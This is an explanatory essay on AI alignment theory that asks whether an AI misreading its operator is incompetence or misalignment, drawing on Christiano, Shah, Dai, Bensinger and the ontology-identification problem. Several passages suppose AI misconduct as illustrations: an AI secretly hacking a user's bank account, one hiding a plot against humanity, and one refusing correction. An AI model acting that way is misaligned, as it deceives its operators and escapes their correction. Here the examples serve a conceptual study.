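# When an AI misreads its operator: competence failure or misalignment?

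## What intent alignment counts as a mistake of competence

In AI safety research, an AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator, the person or group whose instructions it should carry out, wants. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed this definition in 2018. Under it, an AI that honestly misunderstands its operator is still aligned, and its error counts as a lack of competence, like a missing fact or skill. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent (an AI that edits and runs software on its own) for pagination, meaning separate pages with links between them, and the agent builds a list that loads more entries as the reader scrolls. Few people would blame bad motives. A misreading is harder to classify when the AI and the operator model the world with different concepts, and none of the AI's concepts quite matches what the operator has in mind. Calling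 that a lack of competence may hide a separate problem, that of translating between two ways of describing the world.

The pagination mix-up is a real case recorded by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, and they call it misalignment. They studied 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, and define misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer pushes back. Of the 16,118 episodes they kept, 26.95% involved a misread intention, and in 44.10% of those the developer had left a consequential gap in the request. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses "interpretation-level misalignment" for an agent that settles on one reading of a vague request and acts without asking, for example by paying overdue tickets when the user never mentioned automatic payment. Both definitions classify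 actions by whether the user got what he or she asked for. Neither refers to motives, so neither contradicts Christiano's definition, which classifies agents by what they are trying to do. The conceptual difficulty arises from his usage, because it counts misreadings as something other than alignment failures.

### Four ways for an aligned assistant to fail

Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He gives the example of a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants, and names four ways in which the assistant can fail and still be aligned. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about what H wants at that moment. They may miss an action's bad side effect because they do not know some fact about the world. They may foresee the side effect but not know that H would mind it. They may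 also build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

Only the misunderstood instruction and the unknown preference are misreadings, in the sense that the assistant has a false view of what H wants or of what H's words mean. For example, a cleaner who throws out a stack of old newspapers may know exactly what the stack is and that it will be gone for good, but not know that H was keeping it. The unaligned successor is on the list as a different sort of failure, and it shows that a failure of competence could be a catastrophe.

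Under this definition, a bad decision about whether to ask can also be a mistake of competence. An aligned assistant who is unsure what H wants will weigh how much the choice matters to H, how good its current guess is and how annoying the question would be. It may weigh these badly, for example because it doesn't understand when it is all right to interrupt. So an agent that guesses when it should have asked may have made two mistakes of competence, one about the request and one about the value of asking. The payment agent's action alone doesn't show whether it made these mistakes or gives no weight to the user's wishes.

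That is a weakness of any definition by motive, and Christiano concedes that his is "extremely imprecise". Nobody has a settled account of what it means for a machine-learning system to try to do something. Christiano rejects equating what a system is trying to do with the objective that its training optimised, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximise it. The notion also doesn't apply to the least capable systems, since an assistant that cannot recognise H or communicate with H is hardly aligned or misaligned with anyone.

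Christiano has kept the definition but given it a narrower name. In December 2021 he told the interviewer Daniel Filan that by alignment he meant, more specifically, "intent alignment". His stereotype of a misaligned AI was one at cross purposes with humanity, such as an AI that wants paperclips when people want human flourishing. His 2019 talk *AI alignment landscape* places intent alignment as one part of the wider job of "making AI go well", so an AI can be intent aligned while much of that job remains undone.

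### Trying to do whatever someone wants

"A is trying to do what H wants" has two readings, and Christiano chooses between them. Philosophers call them *de dicto* (about what is said) and *de re* (about the thing). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* sets out the classic example, which W. V. Quine gave in 1956. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" may mean that Ralph believes there are spies, or that there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy. Statements about desires are ambiguous in the same way. Crawford (2008), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, discusses another of Quine's sentences, "I want a sloop", which may express a wish for some sloop or other, or for one particular sloop.

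The difference is one of scope, that is, of whether "some" falls inside or outside the attitude. For an AI and its operator the two readings are:

- De dicto: A tries that [for some x, H wants x and A does x].
- De re: for some x, H wants x and [A tries to do x].

In the first formula, the de dicto reading, the brackets enclose A's aim, which includes H's wanting. A can have that aim while being wrong about which x H wants. In the second, the de re reading, the brackets enclose only A's trying. H's wanting is outside them, as a fact about H, so A must be aiming at the specific x that H wants. If the coding agent was trying to give the developer whatever the developer wanted, it passes the de dicto test. It fails the de re test because the developer wanted page links and the agent was not trying to build them. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so an assistant that mistakenly buys apples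 for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned by his definition. He grants that the de re reading would be defensible, and other researchers have disputed where he draws the line.

Neither reading implies the other. A trading program might aim only to raise the value of a portfolio, and its owner might want exactly that. The program meets the de re condition, since it is trying to do something the owner wants, but not the de dicto condition, since the owner's wishes have no part in its aim. If the owner decides to sell everything and give the money away, the program will keep trying to raise the portfolio's value. An AI with the de dicto aim would change course as soon as it learned of the decision. The de dicto reading is attractive to engineers as a target in large part because the same aim still applies when the operator's wishes change.

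The philosophers' examples fit this case loosely in one respect. Someone who wants any sloop at all is not wrong about anything, whereas the coding agent had a definite thing in mind and it was the wrong thing. A closer parallel is a case Crawford uses for another purpose, in which a man is looking for the only exit from an underground car park he has never been in before. He is still looking for the exit even if he is walking towards a broom cupboard. Crawford counts this search as tying the man to one particular exit, whether or not he knows which door it is, so the case is closer to the "particular boat" reading than to the "any boat" reading. The labels are therefore less tidy than the two formulas, and the formulas are what matter here.

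Quine distrusted the de re formula, for a reason that bears on AI. In his story, which Crawford retells, Ralph sees a suspicious man in a brown hat and takes him for a spy. Ralph has also seen the same man at the beach, grey-haired, without realising it was him. He knows the man at the beach as Ortcutt, thinks him a pillar of the community, and denies that Ortcutt is a spy. Whether Ralph believes *of Ortcutt* that he is a spy seems to depend on how one describes Ortcutt, and a formula with a bare "x" outside the belief has no room for descriptions. Philosophers have since proposed several ways round this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry favours one on which Quine's argument fails. But the worry still applies to AI, because the de re reading puts the same x into H's wants and A's efforts. This presupposes a single thing that both can have in mind, however each describes it.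 That assumption is harmless with page links, but where A and H divide up the world differently, there may be no such x.

The de dicto reading only partly avoids this problem. It allows A to be wrong about x, but A's aim still includes the thought "H wants x", which A has to frame in whatever terms it has. Christiano admits that "what H wants" is itself unclear.

### Motivation and competence, or definition and optimisation

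Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who later joined Google DeepMind, read the definition as dividing the problem of AI safety into two tasks, building an AI that is trying to do what we want and making it competent enough to succeed. Shah called this the motivation-competence decomposition and compared it with definition-optimisation, the decomposition that researchers had mostly used until then. In definition-optimisation, we first define the behaviour we want, typically as a utility function that gives every outcome a score, and then work out how to build a system that achieves it.

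A misreading is a different kind of error on the definition-optimisation and motivation-competence views. On the first view, a system that works from a wrong account of what its operator wants has the wrong definition, and people who hold this view expect disaster to come from such errors. Their reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a stand-in for a goal tends to diverge from the goal once something optimises hard for it, so a slight error in the definition can produce a very bad outcome. On the second view, the same wrong account is an ordinary mistake by a well-meaning assistant.

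Shah gave several reasons for preferring to split the problem into motivation and competence. The main one is that this split puts the urgent difficulty in one half. An AI that is trying to do what we want will make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction, whereas the other split leaves hard and dangerous problems in both halves. He also noted that people seem to manage motivation already. We can imagine a person who sincerely tries to help, but can hardly imagine one who could write down the best behaviour for someone else's goals, let alone carry it out. He expected safety to degrade more gradually too, because incompetence tends to cause small problems and an AI with a slightly flawed motive might still be open to correction. The motivation-competence split also leaves room for conversation between the AI and the person, which is hard to fit into a plan that begins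 with a finished definition. Finally, he said that years of modelling AI systems as utility maximisers had produced many negative results and few positive ones.

Shah also listed drawbacks. Little research had used the scheme, and it is informal, whereas utility functions have a worked-out mathematical theory. Many of his colleagues, though not Shah himself, thought that any sufficiently intelligent system would behave like a utility maximiser anyway, which would bring the old problems back.

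Wei Dai doubted that motivation and competence can be separated. Suppose someone solves motivation by building a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H. There is no obvious way to add competence to the imitation. One could give it a superintelligent question-answering machine, but it might carelessly ask a question that sets the machine working towards some harmful end. Shah attributed this mistake to the imitation's incompetence, and when Dai pressed him about the combined system, he said it had no single motivation to assess. Christiano said the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. How the accident is classified therefore depends on whether one takes A to be the imitation alone or the combined system.

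Shah's argument depends most on the claim that well-meant mistakes are rarely catastrophic, which is a forecast about what those mistakes will be like. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) still use a version of this claim in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which separates misalignment from mistakes by what the AI knows. Misalignment is harm that the AI knowingly causes against the developer's intent, while a mistake is harm that it did not know it would cause, as when an AI running a power grid burns out a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. They leave mistakes out of the paper because they expect testing and other standard safety engineering to deal with them.

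Their "knowingly" is broad, however. It covers a model that training has taught to "honestly believe" that the developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good, so an error does not count as a mistake just because the model is sincere. Such a model knows what the developer thinks and disagrees. If a model instead misunderstood the developer's wishes because it lacked the concepts to express them, its error would, on a plain reading, count as a mistake. It is less clear whether ordinary testing would catch that error, since testers can only look for the errors they think of.

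### A missing fact or a missing concept

A world model is an agent's internal representation of how the world is and how it changes. The agent's ontology is the set of concepts and variables it uses in that representation. Two people with the same ontology can disagree about the facts. For example, both may know what a bridge is, but only one has heard that this bridge is closed. A misreading can come from either the facts or the ontology, and the two kinds look alike to an observer.

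In the pagination case, the developer and the agent share the concepts of page links and endless scrolling. The agent lacks only one fact, which of the two the developer meant, and the developer can supply it in a sentence.

Suppose a gardening AI has a world model that describes plants by species, size, growth rate and need for water, and its owner asks it to pull up the weeds. A weed is roughly a plant that grows where the gardener does not want it, so a poppy is a weed in the vegetable bed but not in the flower border. From examples, the AI may learn to pull up dandelions and spare lettuces, and this rule will work for a while. But no number of extra facts about species and growth rates will turn the rule into the owner's concept, because that concept depends on the owner's plans for each bed, and the AI has no variable for those plans. It needs either a new variable or a translation,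 which is a mapping from concepts in the owner's world model to concepts in its own.

Mismatches can also arise because the AI's concepts are finer than the operator's. Shah and colleagues say that AI systems could have good representations of domains that people do not grasp natively, and they credit AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. An operator's instructions about such a domain will use much coarser terms than the AI's own, so one word may correspond to several different things in the AI's model.

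A defender of Christiano's classification can reply that acquiring a concept is a kind of learning. A new gardener who doesn't know what counts as a weed is simply ignorant and learns within a week or two, and nobody questions his or her motives in the meantime. That seems right for human beginners, but they arrive with nearly all of the owner's other concepts, including those of a plan and of a place where something belongs. An AI might instead become extremely good at predicting what the owner will say or do on hearing the word "weed", and even at using the word to get the response it is after, and still have nothing in its world model that picks out the plants the owner means. If improving at those skills eventually teaches the AI to link the word to those plants, then "competence" is a fair name for what was missing. Otherwise, an AI could grow more capable for years without getting any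 closer to making that link.

Three questions, which are not taken from the work cited above, help in comparing such cases: would more information correct the error, can A represent what H means, and would A accept correction? For the coding agent, the answer to all three is presumably yes, so calling its error a mistake of competence is natural and harmless. If A cannot represent what H means, the fault is in A's concepts, and more information helps only if it leads A to form new ones. If A refuses correction even though it understands that it was wrong about H's wishes, it is not trying to do what H wants, and Christiano's own definition would count it as misaligned. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets its operator correct, redirect or stop it, and helps the operator do so.

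The answers can also depend on one another. A correction is another message in H's vocabulary, so the AI can misread it too. When the owner points at a poppy in the border and tells the gardening AI to leave it alone because it isn't a weed, the AI may comply at once. It will then record an exception for that plant, for poppies, or for tall red flowers, since those are the concepts it has. Next spring it will spare the poppies among the lettuces, where the owner does consider them weeds.

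## The assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges

Christiano's own example of an honest mistake is simpler than the gardening AI. The assistant, A, thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Both know what apples and oranges are and what it means to prefer one to the other. A has one fact wrong, and H can correct this by saying "oranges, please", because A will understand what H means.

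The case for calling the mistake a competence failure is strongest here. If the mistake made A misaligned, A would become aligned as soon as H told it about the preference, even though it had learned nothing else. It would become misaligned again if H stopped preferring oranges without telling it. Christiano's usage avoids this, because on his account an assistant who knew everything about H would make fewer mistakes but would be no more aligned. H can fairly fault A for not asking before it left.

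### When A should ask

An aligned assistant might decide whether to ask or guess by comparing the expected losses. Suppose, for illustration, that H loses 10 units of value from a wrong purchase and 1 unit from being asked a question, and that H's answer always leads A to the right fruit. Let p be the chance that A's guess is wrong. The expected loss is 10p if A buys without asking and 1 if A asks first, so A should ask when 10p > 1, or when p is above 10%. In general, the threshold is the loss from the question divided by the loss from the mistake.

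A can do this sum correctly and still get the wrong answer. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance of error, but H wants something else on 40% of such errands. A calculates an expected loss of 0.5 from buying straight away, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking, so it doesn't ask. The true expected loss is 4. Over a hundred errands, H loses about 400, compared with the 50 A expected and the 100 H would have lost if A had asked every time. This is still a competence failure, because A overestimates how much it knows.

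More information can correct this mistake too. If A were right about the 5%, it would make four or more wrong purchases in only about one in a thousand runs of ten errands. An assistant trying to do what H wants will take such a run as evidence against its estimate and start asking more often. If it carries on as before, it either cannot learn from the run or does not care about it, and we can't tell which from its purchases alone.

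How much the bad estimate matters depends on the stakes. In the table a question always costs 1.

| Situation | Cost of a wrong purchase | Ask when p exceeds | If A thinks p is 5% | If A knows p is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H can easily swap the fruit | 2 | 50% | Buy | Buy |
| The original errand | 10 | 10% | Buy | Ask |
| The wrong fruit could make H seriously ill | 1,000 | 0.1% | Ask | Ask |

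A's overconfidence changes its decision only on the original errand, assuming A knows which situation it is in. If A doesn't know about H's allergy, it will use the figures for an ordinary errand and buy the fruit.

Designers of AI agents now use more elaborate versions of this calculation. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats an agent's decision to interrupt its user as a value-of-information problem, which Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966) formulated as whether reducing uncertainty before acting is worth the effort or expense. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that some existing agents rely on a confidence threshold that has to be tuned for each task, while others ignore how the stakes vary between decisions. Their own agent weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis,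 flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

The swap in the table also has a counterpart in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), whose method simulates what the agent would gain from asking a question and from acting and letting the user correct it. The method achieved more with fewer questions than those it was compared with. OpenAI gives its models similar advice in a rule that *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces. The models should usually attempt the task, and may state a trivial assumption for the user to correct, but should take more care over actions that are hard to reverse, such as making a payment or sending a text meant for a spouse that might go to an ex. Both approaches rely on the agent's own estimate of what the user may want, so an agent that estimates a probability of 5% when the true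 figure is 40% can go wrong in the same way as A.

The calculation also assumes that A understands the answer. If A misunderstands it with probability q and then buys the wrong fruit, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 10q, and A should ask only if p exceeds q by more than 10 percentage points. With apples and oranges, q is close to zero. If H's instruction uses concepts with no counterpart in A's model, q may be as high as p, in which case asking bothers H without reducing the chance of a mistake.

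### The argument that led to the definition

Christiano published his definition on 7 April 2018, after several days of argument about assistants that make more serious mistakes than buying the wrong fruit. Alex Zhu's *Reframing misaligned AGI's* (2018) describes one such assistant (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's). It tries its hardest to serve its employer's values and asks for help when things are unclear. But it has no innate sense of pain, empathy or love, and has learned everything it knows about people from Wikipedia. It follows instructions in a way that seems sensible to it and ruins the task. Zhu presented this as misaligned AI. One reader replied that the problem was "basically ignorance", which a smarter or more aware assistant would overcome. Zhu accepted that a smart enough AI with correctly specified values would serve them,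 but expected it to go through a stage of trying and failing first.

The commenters on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) disagreed about a more specific case. A user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing this is against the user's morals. Christiano called the hack a "competence failure". He thought a competent AI could easily avoid it, and that it was not bad enough to make the AI impossible to correct. The case would have been different if the AI had hidden the hack because it knew the user would otherwise object.

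A commenter named William classed the same hack as a failure of intent. The AI had formed a rough model of the user's morals and then optimised that model too hard. William argued that an AI can avoid this without understanding the user better, as long as it knows that optimising a rough model of someone's values can lead to results they don't want. Christiano thought the AI lacked a fact about its user, as the fruit buyer does, while William thought it lacked caution about its own guesses. In the shopping calculation, that caution would mean raising its estimate of p as its plan became stranger. This sounds like a skill, which favours Christiano's label, but an AI without it will energetically pursue its own version of the user's values, so William's label is understandable too.

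Dai wanted to know where honest errors end. Suppose a hand-written algorithm infers what a user wants and usually does it well, but fails to infer that the user objects to "mindcrime", meaning harm to conscious minds that exist only inside a computation. Dai took Christiano to be committed to calling this AI aligned. But errors vary in many ways, and Dai thought there must be "some types or severities" at which Christiano would stop saying that the AI was trying to do what its user wanted. (Vanessa Kosoy later asked where to draw the same line for an AI that starts from false assumptions about human behaviour.)

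Dai suggested a formal test in which an AI counts as X% aligned if, given infinite computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible in the universe. Christiano objected that the score would depend on things unrelated to alignment, such as whether the AI accidentally blows up the world in a physics experiment. Unlimited computing power might remove that risk, since the AI could work through every possible theory of physics, but it would also remove most of the difficulties that alignment researchers want to study. A designer could probably pass the test by building detailed emulations of human brains and running them very fast, which is unlike any approach Christiano found promising. The test also doesn't show what an AI will do on a real computer. Given unlimited computing power and full information about H, the shopping assistant would buy oranges, but the assistant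 H actually has buys apples.

Christiano gave the AI's imperfect models of people as an example of what the test leaves out, and said they seemed extremely important in practice. Dai pointed out that Christiano's own definition also leaves them out, since it doesn't count errors about what people want as failures of alignment. Christiano replied that an AI that fails to notice that mindcrime is a problem has made a moral error while trying to do what its user wants. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone, he said, is misaligned, because it knows that its user doesn't want this and hides the plot for that reason. He added that an AI could, in principle, kill everyone by mistake, even secretly, while trying to do what its user wants. He thought any sensible definition of alignment would have to allow for this.

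On this answer, alignment depends on whether A acts against what it knows H wants, not on how much harm results. An assistant that knows H wants oranges, buys apples anyway and hides the receipt is misaligned, even though the harm is trivial. An honest assistant might cause a catastrophe and still be aligned. This test is easy to apply when A has a definite belief about H's wishes, but much harder to apply to Dai's algorithm, which has no beliefs about mindcrime. We would have to decide whether a program that optimises a formula for H's wishes is trying to satisfy H or only the formula, and Christiano's two cases don't settle that.

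He argued that nobody will build an AI that knows every morally relevant fact, so anyone who speaks of aligned or safe AI must mean a milder standard that allows for reasonable trade-offs, such as when to ask. He did not claim to have made that standard precise, and nobody else had yet done so. He thought it would be easier after more progress on the problem itself. Dai thought the vagueness was dangerous in the meantime, because when a researcher says an approach can achieve alignment, readers who take the word in a broader sense may make serious policy errors.

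### Urgent problems that count as competence

When Shah later recast the definition as a split between motivation and competence, Dai objected that this puts some crucial and urgent problems under competence, which suggests that they matter less. These include helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. A well-meaning AI might also do damage itself. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, offer them pleasures as hard to resist as a much stronger form of video game addiction, or persuade them with wrong moral arguments while sincerely trying to help.

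A question about fruit takes H a moment to answer and leaves H's tastes unchanged. But Dai compared a human to a badly designed AI that has passed safety tests on only a narrow range of inputs. If a far more powerful AI asks such a person to make unfamiliar choices, the questions may corrupt the values they are meant to reveal. So A may need considerable competence just to ask safely.

Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would probably realise that it should help people to understand their values, and should do nothing irreversible and high-impact until they had. He was less hopeful about manipulation, because an AI would need to be very competent to defend against it, but he thought that problem was further away. Dai asked how an AI could tell which actions have a high impact before it knows what its user values. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might think it vital to stop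 humanity from settling space, and would then see almost any other use of their resources as an irreversible loss. The AI can be this cautious only if it is already fairly sure what the user's values are. With the unknown allergy in the shopping example, A cannot tell that it should ask if it doesn't know how harmful a mistake would be.

Christiano conceded part of Dai's objection. In the original post, he had justified his narrow definition partly by saying that the problems it leaves out are much less urgent. He now said he shouldn't have written this, because it is bad to use a definition "to try to implicitly prioritize or deprioritize research". He still wanted to keep the two sets of problems separate so that people could compare their importance openly, but he no longer presented the ranking as obvious.

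He based his own ranking on estimates. He put the chance that AI would be clearly superhuman within 20 years, in subjective time, at more than one in three, and guessed that in those cases alignment failures would destroy about 20% of the value of the future. This is an expected loss of roughly 0.3% a year. He thought other work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective. Someone with different estimates could accept his definition and still rank competence problems first.

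Dai also denied that the split divides the problem cleanly, again using the example of the human imitation that asks its oracle, the question-answering machine, a careless question. With a correct utility function, Dai said, engineers could reuse the function in each improved maximiser and trace any accident to either the function or the maximiser. Dai then supposed that safety researchers had worked out in advance which questions were safe. Shah said that this would make the imitation more competent. Dai found it very odd not to count such work as part of solving alignment, since its purpose would be to keep the whole system from turning against its operator.

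Christiano held that the combined system isn't aligned in situations where the imitation would ask an unsafe question. Awkwardly, as Dai put it back to him, this means the system is aligned while the imitation is still deciding what to ask, then becomes unaligned through its own incompetence. Alignment would then depend on the situation the system is in, and Dai asked when anyone could call the problem solved for a given AI. The same could happen with the shopping assistant. Suppose A, still trying to please H, hands the errand to a buying agent and fails to notice that the apple growers are paying that agent. A has made a mistake of competence, but the agent now doing H's shopping is not trying to do what H wants.

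Christiano and Shah did not think the older split between defining what we want and optimising for it does any better. It doesn't apply to systems made of several agents either, and both expected that it would not apply to many of the AIs people actually build.

### Bensinger's broader definition

Christiano had taken the word "alignment" partly from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had previously said "control problem" and switched in 2017 after an email discussion that Bensinger started. In the 2018 exchange, however, Bensinger defined the problem more broadly than Christiano did. Under his definition, developers should be able to use AGI for at least some ambitious purposes "without inadvertently causing anything terrible to happen", judged by the operator's explicit and implicit preferences. Since developers can't foresee every way a system might fail,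 an aligned system should fail gracefully. If they make a moral error by their own standards, it should not automatically lead to catastrophe.

Bensinger's definition allows A some mistakes, and the ordinary apple buyer can meet it because nothing terrible happens. If H has a fatal apple allergy that A doesn't know about, A is still aligned by Christiano's definition, since its motives are the same. Bensinger's definition would also require some safeguard, such as a habit of asking about allergies before buying food for someone new. Honest errors therefore count against alignment under his definition once they are bad enough, which answers Dai's question about severity. But this makes "aligned" harder to apply, because one has to say how many safeguards are enough against dangers nobody has thought of.

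Christiano tested the broader definition with a list of errors an AI might make. It might accept a risk of extinction that its operator would, on reflection, find far too high. It might give in to someone who credibly threatens to blow up the world, when it should have refused. It might miss an unexpected argument for developing as fast as possible, and so lose half the value of the universe. He counted none of these as alignment problems, because people would face them with or without AI. Similarly, an AI may well prove the computer science conjecture that P does not equal NP, but that doesn't make the conjecture an alignment problem. He allowed that an AI that took control from people and then could never resolve such questions would probably be a failure of alignment.

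Zhu had thought of every item on the list as an alignment failure, and expected an AI trying to do the right thing to make a mistake of this kind by default. To be safe, it would have to consult its operator first. Christiano thought it could usually tell when to ask. He argued that an AI needs very little sophistication to notice that a permanent agreement is a serious matter, even if judging which ones are good may take an extraordinary amount. He said Zhu seemed to imagine an AI "really smart in some ways and implausibly dumb in others". Dai asked why that was implausible, since a training method may work much better for some abilities than for others.

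## The diamond maker whose physics changes

An AI can start with exactly its operator's concepts and stop sharing them after learning something. The standard example is an AI whose only job is to make diamond. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose diamond because it seemed to allow a goal with no vagueness. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. This let researchers set aside the complexity of human values, assume the AI had unlimited computing power, and ask what program would make as much diamond as physics allows. Yudkowsky thought the problem was still extremely hard. An early version of the definition said "three" instead of "four", until a reader queried it. The mistake was serious, because carbon atoms bonded to three others make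 graphite, but changing one word fixed it.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a website Yudkowsky set up to explain such research, describes an error that is harder to fix. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but have never heard of nuclei. Their AI learns physics from them, so atoms are the basic objects in its world model. It represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it, and its goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. At this point the AI and the programmers agree about what carbon is. Then the AI runs experiments and finds evidence that atoms have parts.

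If the AI's design allows it to consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, it can never come to believe in nuclei. Arbital expects it to conclude instead that it lives in a universe of true atoms, where an enormous computer simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, and nobody can say what that would look like. One could say that this AI has a false belief, because it gives no probability to universes made of quarks, or that it has a strange goal, because it acts as if nothing in those universes matters. Arbital points out that both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so watching the AI would not tell us whether to blame its knowledge or its motives.

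A more flexible AI would accept the new physics and then have to decide what "carbon" in its goal refers to in its new model. According to Arbital, this "utility rebinding" has no known formula, although common sense suggests choosing nuclei with six protons. Today's programmers know about nuclei, but our picture of fundamental physics is less than a century old and may change again. The problem would probably arise much sooner, though. A realistic AI would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamond before it discovered any new physics.

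In an unsigned comment under the page, a reader objects that the difficulty arises only from how the example is set up. The reader argues that nobody should write a goal directly in terms of a model's basic objects. An AI that learned from experience what people mean by a word could use the same method again after its model of physics changed, and its beliefs about the word would probably adjust by themselves. The reader grants that getting AI systems to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, but finds this a strange way to describe it.

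The objection is fair, and Christiano's classification needs a different example anyway. The diamond maker isn't trying to do what its operator wants, so it fails the de dicto test whatever it makes, like the trading program that only raises the value of a portfolio. Suppose instead that A is trying to do whatever H wants, that H has asked for as much diamond as possible, and that A has just learned about nuclei, which H has never heard of.

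### Three translations of "carbon"

A now needs a translation of H's word into its new model. Three candidates are:

- the six-proton rule, on which any nucleus with six protons is carbon;
- the carbon-12 rule, on which a nucleus must also have exactly six neutrons;
- the acceptance rule, on which a stone is diamond if H would accept it as diamond.

Natural carbon is about 98.9% carbon-12, and nearly all the rest is carbon-13, which has one more neutron. Every diamond anyone has ever dug up counts as a diamond under all three rules. The chance that an atom inside a stone and its four neighbours are all carbon-12 is 0.989⁵, or about 0.95, so the carbon-12 rule counts about 95% of the atoms that the six-proton rule counts. That share hardly varies from stone to stone, so the two counts differ by a nearly constant factor, and A would make the same choices under either rule as long as it only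 collects stones from the ground.

The rules come apart when A starts to manufacture.

| Stone | Six-proton rule | Carbon-12 rule | Acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined diamond | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Pure carbon-13, about 8% heavier | Counts | Doesn't count | Probably counts |
| Pure carbon-14, which is radioactive | Counts until it decays | Doesn't count | Depends on what H knows |
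| A perfect-looking fake | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts, if H judges by eye |

If carbon-13 stones are slightly cheaper to make, an A that uses the six-proton rule will make only those. H will then receive nothing that counts as diamond under the carbon-12 rule.

Learning more physics doesn't help A choose a rule. A can measure the mass of each isotope, the strength of each bond and the time it takes half of a carbon-14 diamond to turn to nitrogen (about 5,700 years). Each measurement helps it count the atoms that satisfy a given rule. But even with a complete theory of physics, A could calculate every total exactly and still not know which one H asked it to maximise.

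Facts about H might determine which translation is right. The isotope hardly matters if H wants the diamond for cutting tools, but it would matter for a ring, because carbon-14 is radioactive. But H may have had no purpose in mind that bears on neutrons, and has certainly never formed an opinion about them. A could try to predict what H would say after hearing the facts. Suppose H would accept carbon-14 if A first explained that it bonds just like ordinary carbon, would reject it if A first explained that it is radioactive, and would stick to either answer. A then knows everything about how H would respond, but the responses don't determine a single translation.

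Arbital makes a similar point about values by comparing the carbon-14 question with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People used to value whole human minds. Once they think of minds as having parts, they have to decide how much they care about a creature with some of these parts, such as empathy and planning, but not others, such as fully developed language. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions has answered the question about chimpanzees, perhaps without noticing. In the same way, if A adopts the six-proton rule, it has decided for H whether radioactive stones are worth having. Yudkowsky's written definition also decides this, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written it. Christiano commented that he doubted diamond was much easier than the things we really care about.

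Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X. Someone who valued warmth for its own sake should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. This works well when there is only one Y. But if that person had grouped the heat of a fireplace with the heat of a chilli pepper, the new model would separate them, and the person might decide to value both or might reconsider one. H's "carbon" groups several nuclei together in the same way. Consistency doesn't require keeping the original value, since a person who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent as one who kept caring. Arbital's case for keeping it appeals to the unsorted intuitions people have before they adopt any theory.

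### De Blanc's map from the new model to the old

Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the first formal treatment of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He used the term "ontological crisis" for what an agent faces when it replaces its model of the world and its old goal may no longer be well defined. He looked for a systematic way to adapt the old goal to the new model.

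The models are simple ones. Each has a finite number of hidden states. An action moves the agent from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces sensor readings with certain probabilities. The goal is a utility function U, which gives every state of the old model a score. De Blanc's method constructs a map φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state the score of the old state it maps to. Because φ may be uncertain, the new score is an average:

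U′(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U(t)

Here s is a state of the new model, t is a state of the old one, and φ(t | s) is the probability that s corresponds to t.

To find φ, the method also constructs a second map from the old model back to the new one, then tests how well each model can stand in for the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back should give a result close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measured each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and had a program search for the two maps with the smallest total divergence.

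The test case was an agent in a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four squares, it can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five squares. In the best result from ten searches, the new squares correspond to the old ones as follows:

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
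|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

Only new square 5 maps to old square 4, so the agent should walk to the new right end. Most people would agree, though de Blanc allowed that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might stop one square short, because the corridor is longer than it expected. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same square, and whoever set the goal could have meant either. The method selects the new end because that square looks and behaves like the old one, without accounting for why anyone wanted the agent to stand there.

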